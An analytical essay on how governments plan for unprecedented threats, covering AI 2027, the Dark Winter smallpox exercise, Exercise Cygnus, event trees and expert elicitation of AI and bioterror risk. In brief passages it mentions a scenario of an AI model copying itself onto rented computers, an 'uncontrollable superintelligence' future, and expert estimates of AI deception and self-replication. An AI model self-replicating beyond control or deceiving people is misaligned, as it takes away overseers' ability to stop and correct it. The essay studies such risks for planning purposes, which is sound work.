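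The authors also had to choose a year. When they began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median estimate, meaning he thought the key developments were as likely to come before it as after. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and, as *Introducing AI 2027* admits, because changing it would have been annoying. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less considers it the most likely year, but still thinks the event will probably not happen then. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, said that almost nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story.

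A single story leaves out the alternatives and tends to leave out surprises too. Any particular war, financial crash or technical dead end is unlikely, so an author looking for the most probable next step will skip it. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens may be high, and most would slow AI down. This may be one reason AI advances faster in the story than in its authors' median estimates.

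### Worst cases and grids

Planners can instead write only a worst case, as the UK does for its risk register. This shows how much capacity a bad outcome would require, but it leaves out milder versions, for which the same countermeasures might be excessive, and versions that differ in kind. It also isn't necessarily the worst that could happen. According to a flu planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a new virus could be both highly transmissible and severe, and pandemics significantly worse than the official worst case are possible.

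The most systematic method is to choose the factors, divide the range of each into steps and sample combinations across all of them. This is straightforward for flu, because deaths equal the population multiplied by the share who fall ill and the share of ill people who die. In the UK, an illness rate of 10% and a fatality rate of 0.1% would give about 6,560 deaths, compared with 820,000 in the official worst case. A computer can calculate the combinations in between, and planners can see at what point hospitals would run out of beds.

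This is much harder for AI. GO-Science's six factors, with five possible scores each, make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and nobody has a formula that converts a security score of 2 into deaths or economic damage. Sampling would also miss anything outside those factors. Still, a grid makes omissions easier to find, because the authors have to state the range they intended to cover. They could use one to check a small set of written scenarios for gaps, even without a model of the consequences.

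### What scenarios do to judgement

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but can make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman named Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

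They found the same effect in experts. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they divided 115 participants into two groups. Most were professional analysts, and many had experience of using scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

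This is a good reason to distrust how likely a detailed story like AI 2027 seems. But it isn't clear which group was further from the truth. The first group may have estimated too low because its members hadn't thought of an invasion as a reason to break off relations. One of the main purposes of scenarios is to make planners think of such causes. It would be safer for planners to read a scenario for possible causes and then estimate the chance of the general event rather than of the story.

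Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had imagined, he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). But trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined concrete, familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. If this holds for officials, a pandemic scenario might raise their estimates of that threat's likelihood, while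 an abstract scenario about misaligned AI might lower them, whatever the actual risks.

There is less evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found in an experiment with management students that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) tested how experts judged investments in real infrastructure. The experts became more favourable to an investment after considering it in a scenario where it would be useful, and less favourable after one where it wouldn't. That is a sensible response, but it means whoever picks the scenario can influence the decision. Neither study could establish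 whether the decisions turned out better.

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result for AI. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected, both of which a scenario's author can specify in a sentence.

The RAND review also found that nobody has systematically replicated the most influential forecasting models, and that forecasters have no track record on AGI because it is a one-time event. The review isn't a systematic survey of the literature, and language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It also largely assumes that AI progress will continue and doesn't develop a scenario of long stagnation. Despite these limits, I know of no reason to think that written scenarios have a better record than the forecasts the review examined.

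### Whether officials read scenarios as predictions

GO-Science repeatedly states that its scenarios are not predictions, as do many other scenario writers. AI 2027 is less clear. Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast" on the Lawfare podcast, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted the team's words "We predict". According to Longterm Wiki, the authors complained in a later post that newspapers had presented their most likely year as a confident forecast. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate had moved to about 2030. Readers who had taken 2027 as a prediction could easily think it had failed, although he had never been confident in that year.

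Journalists and the public may misread a scenario without much effect on policy. It matters more if officials do, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic offers some evidence. The UK had planned for pandemics with up to 750,000 deaths in the worst case. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer cited a worst-case planning assumption of 65,000 deaths, which made headlines. By the following March, 457 people in the UK were known to have died.

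Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the UK's four governments, warned in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) that decision-makers in emergencies tend to assume the worst case when they lack information, and to commit resources accordingly. The alternative was to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose consciously between the two. She also found that ministers and officials had expected too much of early modelling, which could not be reliable until there were enough data.

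Several people told Hine it had been difficult to switch from a plan based on a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Some thought officials had kept testing suspected cases, tracing contacts and giving out preventive drugs for longer than was useful. This doesn't prove that anyone mistook the worst case for a prediction. Early reports from Mexico were alarming, and Hine judged the overall response proportionate and effective. Oliver, a researcher at the London School of Economics, suggests that any overreaction might have come from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Officials with this aversion could prepare for the worst without thinking it likely. Whatever the reason, the plan continued to shape the response after the evidence had begun to point to a milder disease.

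A worst case can also give a false impression of what the government can do. Hine thought it would be unsatisfactory if the plan implied that responders could cope with thousands more deaths than they were equipped for. She recommended that ministers decide how many deaths to prepare for and make sure plans existed for that number.

GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 AI scenarios for its own planning. The department treated high AI capability as an assumption rather than an uncertainty, which makes the exercise look more like a forecast. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it judged most relevant for testing its policies because all three assume advanced AI. It left out both futures in which progress slows, so the exercise could not show which investments would be wasted if AI fell short of expectations.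 It also left out Open Frontier, in which criminals and hostile states have easy access to capable AI and cyber attacks often disrupt essential services.

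## How exercises stage an event that has not happened

An exercise is a staged event in which officials act out or discuss their response to a scenario, often with little time and incomplete information. Unlike reading a scenario, taking part in an exercise requires them to make decisions. The script of Dark Winter, a 2001 American smallpox exercise, is public, so we can check how much of the result its designers had decided in advance.

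### Three meetings in Dark Winter

The Dark Winter exercise took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. According to *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the idea came from John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, doctors at Johns Hopkins University, designed the exercise with two colleagues from ANSER, a research institute.

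Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council, which advises the US president. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself.

In the scenario, attackers release smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta on 1 December 2002, infecting 3,000 people. The council first hears of it eight days later, when people have begun to fall ill. It has 12 million doses of vaccine for a population of 280 million. The script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), gives the players these figures at their three meetings:

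| Meeting | Reported cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | none reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | none |

At the first meeting Keating wanted to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours, which would have used 29% of the national stock. The council decided instead to vaccinate patients' contacts and essential workers in the affected states, and to set some doses aside for the armed forces. By the second meeting, crowds were mobbing vaccination clinics and two people had died in a riot in Philadelphia. The players accepted vaccine from Russia and ordered emergency production. They left decisions about isolating patients to the states, and the governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma.

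By the third meeting, the vaccine had run out, and no more was due for at least four weeks. The players saw a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. The exercise ended with anonymous letters to newspapers that threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

### The assumption that decided the outcome

The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, as CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reported. One of the players' briefing slides gave a higher number, stating that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

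The projection multiplies the number of cases by ten every 17 days, from 3,000 to 30,000, then 300,000 and finally 3 million. If each person infected three others instead of ten, the number would rise to 9,000, then 27,000 and finally 81,000, which is smaller than 3 million by a factor of about 37.

The designers had studied 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and taken their transmission rate from the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, argues that they chose this outbreak because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely one. The anthropologist Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, describes how unusual the outbreak was. A pilgrim returning to Kosovo from Mecca is thought to have infected 11 people without developing the disease himself, yet none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household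 caught it. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of the cases. It had few good clinics, and up to 30% of its people were unvaccinated. Barrett thinks these conditions, which the players heard nothing about, helped the disease to spread.

Even in Yugoslavia, the disease did not keep spreading at that rate. Tenfold growth from one traveller would have produced 1,000 cases in the third round alone, but the whole outbreak infected 174 people. The government stopped it by imposing a nationwide quarantine and vaccinating the entire population of about 20 million.

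Other experts thought ten was much too high. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg called it three times the historical average, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, a CDC paper by Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), used a rate of three.

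The low estimates are also flawed, because many people in the historical outbreaks were immune. A study described in CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* tried to correct for this and estimated that each patient infected 4 to 6 others, rising to 10 to 12 in hospitals and among poor, crowded populations. It attributed estimates of 10 to 20 to atypical outbreaks. With a rate of 5, Dark Winter's projection would have ended at 375,000 cases, still a catastrophe but an eighth of what the players saw.

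The designers defended their assumptions in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002). They had based the numbers on existing information about smallpox but had not meant them as definitive predictions. They assumed that only about 20% of Americans were still immune, and pointed out that smallpox had never struck such a dense, mobile and unvaccinated population. The 3 million cases were a worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and broad containment measures failed. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) later added that an aerosol attack might spread the disease further than people had assumed, though O'Toole and Inglesby were among the editors of the journal section that published it.

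Planners can reasonably use a rate of ten to test a worst case. But the slide presented an even higher rate as the historical norm. Although another slide called the projection "highly speculative", nobody showed the players a milder one, so they had no way to tell that the size of the disaster depended mostly on a disputed number.

### What the exercise revealed and what it assumed

O'Toole and her colleagues reported that, where possible, the players' decisions changed what happened next, but Lakoff holds that no decision could have averted disaster. The vaccine figures in the script support Lakoff. At the first meeting, the players learned that vaccinating only contacts and key workers, while holding 2.5 million doses for the armed forces, would leave 8.9 million doses, not counting any new outbreaks. They chose something close to this. Two days later in the scenario, political pressure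 led officials to send 1 million doses to each of the three states first attacked and 500,000 to each of 12 more, which used up 9 million doses. Nobody at the table seems to have chosen this; it was written into the script, though a real government might well give in to such pressure.

The riots came from the script as well. Nobody played the public, so the exercise couldn't provide evidence about how Americans would behave in an epidemic. Hamre later told Congress that the players had ended up asking how to save democracy in America, but they were responding to news reports that the designers had written. The designers also gave the players a "highly credible" claim by a defector that Iraq was behind the attack, and Barrett argues that this brought a political agenda into the exercise.

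Some of the findings don't depend on the transmission rate. The country really had only about 12 million usable doses, enough for 4% of the population. The health secretary had the power to make quarantine rules but had never made any, and a legal memo in the script described the conditions for martial law as unclear. The players argued about whether the president should take control of the National Guard, which normally answers to state governors. They also asked for information that no system could supply quickly, such as a forecast of the epidemic's size based on the first cases.

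Lakoff notes that biodefence specialists had identified the main gaps before Dark Winter and designed the exercise to draw attention to them. So the exercise mostly showed senior officials problems that specialists already knew about. That can be useful to officials like Keating, who said afterwards that he had known nothing about a threat that could cause havoc in his state.

The stock of 12 million vaccine doses was a fact, but whether it was too small depended on how many people each case infected. Meltzer and colleagues found that if 100 people were infected at first and each case infected three more, quarantine alone could stop the outbreak, as long as health workers isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day. If each case infected ten more, a country might need to vaccinate nearly everyone, as Yugoslavia did, and 12 million doses would be far too few.

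### From the exercise to a vaccine order

The organisers wanted to influence policy as well as test it. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that O'Toole later joined, described Dark Winter as an attempt to shock influential people in Washington, and quoted O'Toole as saying it had "succeeded magnificently". Nunn testified about it to a House committee in July 2001. After watching a video of the simulated outbreak at a hearing, the committee chairman said he felt as if he had been in the middle of a movie. When he asked how the government had finally brought the epidemic under control, his staff told him that it had not done so in the exercise.

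The attacks of 11 September gave Dark Winter a much larger audience. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. According to Pitt Med, the government ordered new vaccine within a week of that briefing. That autumn, while letters containing anthrax were still causing alarm, a Senate hearing began with a short presentation of the exercise (*Senate Hearing 107-431*). By March 2002 the manufacturer Acambis had a contract for 209 million doses. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited the exercise several times, and Barrett credits the briefings with building support for a national vaccination campaign.

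It is hard to say how much of this Dark Winter caused. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses before the exercise, with the first deliveries due in 2004, and the government would probably have bought more vaccine after September 2001 anyway. The exercise's most plausible effect was to make officials act faster and focus on smallpox. When they suddenly wanted to do something about terrorism, they had a vivid account of a smallpox attack and an obvious item to buy.

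### Acting out an event in place of experience

Before 2001, advocates of biodefence struggled to get attention. According to Lakoff, this was because defence strategists weren't used to thinking of disease as a security problem, and because nobody could estimate the likelihood of an attack that had never happened. Even D. A. Henderson, an advocate who had led the World Health Organization's eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, said the likelihood was small.

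The exercise got around this problem through what Lakoff describes as imaginative enactment, in which officials acted out the attack and drew on that experience instead of statistics. Nunn had spent 24 years on the Senate's armed services committee and had seen plans for almost every kind of threat, but he told Congress that a biological attack fitted none of the existing categories. Hamre said the council had no strategy because "we have never thought our way through it before", and called for many more exercises. Congress and the administration soon had money to spend on biodefence, and the CDC hired the RAND Corporation to run exercises for public health agencies around the country.

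An exercise can provide good evidence about how a government works, as when a former defence official can't say who has the power to close a state border. But the virus and the attackers are simulated, so the exercise adds nothing to what its designers already believed about them. It also provides no evidence about how likely an attack is. Acting one out for two days could still make it seem more likely, because people tend to expect events they have found easy to imagine, as the psychologists' experiments with elections and invented diseases showed.

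*The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, more harshly criticises exercises in the UK, where the law requires emergency services, councils and many companies to hold them. It describes Project Argus, a series of counterterrorism exercises that opened with a bomb in a place such as a shopping centre or nightclub. Participants then worked through set tasks for the first five minutes, the first 15, the first 40 and so on. The essay argues that such exercises claim to prepare people for the unexpected while rehearsing an answer chosen in advance. That is a fair description of a drill, which is useful for teaching staff how to evacuate a building, but it would be a serious fault in an exercise meant to test whether a plan works.

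### What British exercises found before Covid-19

The UK government also ran exercises that produced unwelcome findings. The largest of the later ones was Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, in which more than 900 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency planning groups responded to a simulated severe flu pandemic in its seventh week. Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Social care and the handling of very large numbers of deaths were among the weak points.

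Like Dark Winter, Cygnus started at a point that determined one of its conclusions in advance. It began in week seven, when the disease was already everywhere, so participants could practise coping with it but not stopping it. An exercise that began with the first ten cases might have exposed the lack of a plan for mass testing and contact tracing.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, came closer. It tested the response to an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had caused a large outbreak in South Korea the year before. Participants asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been exposed, and for a system to collect data on patients' contacts. Both needs became urgent four years later. However, the exercise covered only a small outbreak, not the spread of a coronavirus through the whole population.

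After Cygnus, the government acted on some of the lessons by setting up a board to improve readiness for pandemic flu and drafting emergency legislation, which officials later adapted for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the work stopped when the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. When Covid-19 arrived, it had fully put into practice fewer than half of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. The national pandemic strategy still dated from 2011, five years before either exercise, and Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned it when the pandemic began. Her inquiry also concluded that the UK had not learned enough from its exercises and from earlier outbreaks.

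Dark Winter was less balanced than Cygnus but had more effect. It called for something the government could buy, and a national emergency occurred three months later. Cygnus produced a long list of improvements for many organisations that had little reason to hurry. Follow-up seems to depend more on money, timing and political interest than on the quality of the exercise.

### Exercises about advanced AI

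Governments have begun to hold similar exercises about AI. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry for a tabletop exercise about a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second that September and used the results in a January 2025 guide on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. These exercises treated AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem, for which agencies already had procedures and staff.

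A Canadian workshop explored scenarios with much less precedent. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held the one-day event in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the group discussed. Three involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

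| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | about as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | advanced, mostly controllable | people gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | two or more controllable superintelligences | very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | one controllable superintelligence | global tyranny |
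| Rogue ASI | one or more uncontrollable superintelligences | human extinction or loss of power |

The main finding was that governments should start preparing now for all of these futures, including superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested arms control agreements between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in critical areas such as nuclear launch decisions, and a ban on developing superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. The ban would require cooperation between the United States and China, which Canada can encourage but not bring about alone.

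As with Dark Winter, the choice of scenario partly shaped the conclusions. The organisers picked futures that would illustrate neglected risks and sent participants a background paper on them in advance. A group that spends most of a day on superintelligence is likely to conclude that governments should prepare for it. The conclusion may still be right, but the workshop isn't independent evidence for it.

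The Ottawa workshop was also a discussion rather than a role-play, so nobody had to act as a minister with two hours to decide whether to shut down a data centre. It could produce policy ideas, but it was less suited to revealing gaps like those Dark Winter exposed in American quarantine law. A role-play of the case Mengesha and colleagues describe, in which an AI model copies itself onto rented computers, would be better for that because officials would have to find out who could stop it. The answer would be useful even if the scenario never happened, because the same powers might be needed after an ordinary cyber attack.

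### Whether exercises improve performance

There is only weak evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. Organisers usually evaluate an exercise by asking participants soon afterwards what they learned or how confident they feel. O'Toole and her colleagues drew their seven lessons from what the players said during Dark Winter, in testimony to Congress and in interviews. These sources can show that the exercise changed people's minds, but not that the same people would have handled a smallpox attack any better. Because no attack has happened, neither they nor the vaccine has been tested in one.

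Confidence is a particularly poor measure of preparedness. The man who played the defence secretary in Dark Winter recalled feeling very tentative for the first three-quarters of the exercise because the issues were so unfamiliar. If he felt surer by the end, he may have understood epidemics better, or he may only have got used to the script. The UK kept its reputation for being well prepared even after the findings of Cygnus.

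Comparing organisations that hold many exercises with those that hold few would not show whether exercises improve emergency response, because the first group probably also has more money and more interest in emergencies. For fires or mass casualties, researchers could run a fairer test by assigning exercises to some hospitals at random and later giving all of them the same surprise drill. This would not work for a national government preparing for a smallpox attack or a rogue AI system, because there is only one government to test and the event may never happen.

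A staged event can also create problems of its own. *The myth of preparedness* quotes a report on a simulated aircraft accident in which many passengers stayed in their seats, partly because they were waiting for two cabin crew to lead them out and hadn't realised that these crew were supposed to be dead. The organisers learned something about how much passengers rely on the crew and how badly they had signalled who was dead, but they would have needed a second run to separate the two effects.

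The case for exercises is stronger when the aim is to find faults. Cygnus and Alice both identified weaknesses that mattered in 2020, and a missing legal power is a fault whether or not the scenario is realistic. Finding a fault helps only if somebody fixes it, which governments can check by repeating the exercise. They can also change the main assumption between runs, as the designers of Dark Winter effectively did in 2005 with Atlantic Storm, another smallpox exercise. In Atlantic Storm, each person in the first generation of cases infected three others on average, and each person in the second infected 0.25 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022). Applied to Dark Winter's 3,000 initial infections, those rates would give 9,000 new cases and then 2,250, so the epidemic would already be shrinking.

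## How numbers are put on events that have never happened

Dark Winter could show officials how quickly 12 million doses of vaccine might run out, but not how likely a smallpox attack was. Officials also need some idea of that likelihood to decide how much to spend on vaccine, and they can't get it by counting past cases when there are none. They can instead split the event into steps and judge how likely each one is, or ask experts for a probability. Both methods produce numbers that look like the 3% a year for pandemic flu but are based on far less evidence.

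### Multiplying the steps of an attack

An event tree divides an event into a sequence of steps, with a branch for each way a step could turn out. Analysts estimate the probability of each branch and multiply the probabilities along the path that ends in disaster. Engineers use event trees for nuclear reactors, where a particular kind of meltdown may never have happened, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

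Suppose an analyst wants the yearly chance of a mass biological attack and splits it into five steps. All the numbers here are invented:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group decides to try | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| It obtains a dangerous pathogen | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| It grows enough | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| It spreads the pathogen effectively | 27% | 40% | 60% |
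| **All five** | **0.03%** | **0.24%** | **1.8%** |

The low and high estimates for each step differ from the central one by a factor of only 1.5, and few experts would claim to know any of these numbers more precisely than that. But the low and high final answers differ by a factor of about 58. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and typical errors of a factor of 1.5 at each step leave the final answer wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But the errors may well not be independent, because an expert who overrates terrorists' skill will probably do so at every step.

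Multiplying the chances of each step can also give the wrong answer when every estimate is right. Suppose ten groups want to attack. One employs good biologists and has a 90% chance of success at each of three technical steps, while the other nine have a 1% chance. The average chance at each step is about 10%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.1%. The true average chance of completing all three steps is 7.3%, about 75 times higher, because a group that gets past the first step is very likely the skilled one. The analyst should estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, which is harder to judge for an attack nobody has seen.

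### The American bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this method in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, the first in a series that a presidential directive required every two years. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, describe the assessment, which covered 27 natural pathogens and one drug-resistant form of anthrax. Dozens of experts estimated the chance that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given agent, acquire it and so on. DHS used computer models to estimate the harm, then combined these estimates with the experts' to rank the agents. It intended the ranking to guide biodefence spending.

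At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), listed mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, models far more detailed than the data, and basic problems with how DHS represented terrorists. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. DHS had seen a draft that January and replied to it point by point (DHS 2008).

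The most important criticism in practice was that the event tree treated attackers' decisions as chance events, like earthquakes, whereas terrorists look for the best way to achieve their aims. Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, apply the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In their example, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a small expected death toll, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

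This example isn't entirely convincing, because a small average toll can be the right estimate for an unlikely attack even if the attack then happens. The method is more clearly at fault when officials use it to choose countermeasures. Suppose there is a 3% yearly chance of an attack with agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 1% chance of one with agent B, which would kill 8,000. The average toll is 380 deaths a year. If the probabilities are treated as fixed, a perfect vaccine against A appears to save 300 lives a year. But if the attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to B, the average toll is still 320, so the vaccine saves only 60.

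The committee wanted the attackers' choices to be an output of the analysis rather than an input. It proposed models in which the government picks its defences, and the attackers observe them and respond in whatever way best serves their aims. DHS objected that this amounts to planning for the worst case. Its own scientists could not always predict which attack would do the most harm, so terrorists were unlikely to know. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had. DHS also pointed out that the intelligence analysts who supplied its probabilities had considered terrorists' aims. That answers the charge that it ignored the attackers' intelligence, but it doesn't solve the problem with the vaccine, because an estimate made before the government buys a vaccine doesn't change afterwards unless somebody asks the analyst again.

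The two sides also disagreed about how detailed the models should be. For contagious diseases, DHS used models that track how many people are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The committee found that the data could not support this much detail for any agent on the list, so the results gave an illusion of precision. DHS replied that the committee had mistakenly reviewed a model planned for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used this kind of model for only six agents, with inputs from more than 2,800 articles. But a large literature doesn't guarantee agreement. The committee's draft noted that after September 2001, prominent researchers modelled smallpox attacks with good data from past epidemics and still disagreed about which response would be adequate. They took several years to work out that they disagreed mainly because they had made different assumptions about when patients become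 infectious and how fast health workers respond.

DHS accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors, in a formula for the number of attacks terrorists could carry out before the authorities stopped them. DHS calculated that the error changed the risk by a factor of two, not ten as the committee had claimed. The error did not affect the published results, because DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents. The committee also objected to this division, which preserves the ranking but removes the size of the risk. An official could learn that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether either justified a billion-dollar vaccine. DHS replied that the White House had asked for relative risks.

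Outsiders can't settle who was right about the mathematics, because the assessment was classified. DHS said in its defence that it had also ranked the agents with a much simpler scoring method, which confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. This agreement makes a gross error in the ranking less likely, but it also suggests that officials could have produced most of the ranking without the event tree.

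### Asking experts for a probability

An event tree needs a probability for every step, and for an unprecedented threat most of these are expert judgements. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect them. Researchers can also use it to ask about the whole event at once, which avoids multiplying the probabilities but leaves each expert to combine the steps in their head.

The most elaborate attempt so far to estimate the chances of such events is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, explained their reasoning and tried to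 persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe (about 800 million deaths) by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

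Four months of discussion barely changed this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, says that so little change is hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought and had little fear that events would prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when they could be proved wrong.

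The experts weren't a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. The second group's estimates were lower by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this. Wording affects experts' answers too. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full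 automation of labour. The second also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

The 250-fold disagreement about AI mentioned earlier comes from a later study, which Lohn cites. Sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. The average, about 12.5%, would match neither group's view. The concerned group pointed to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

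### Twenty-four risks from AI

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about a much shorter period, the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 79% completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

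The experts estimated that, if governments and companies took no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, both estimates fell to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

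These figures are far higher than the tournament's forecasts, but "catastrophic" had a much broader meaning. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as privacy and democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion. American agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, and by that measure a million deaths is about 100 times as bad as the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

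The figures can't be combined either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated and some categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

Other features of the study may have pushed the estimates up. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to join a study of its dangers. Dividing points among five boxes may also encourage people to put a few in each, which could partly explain why even the least worrying risks got 5%.

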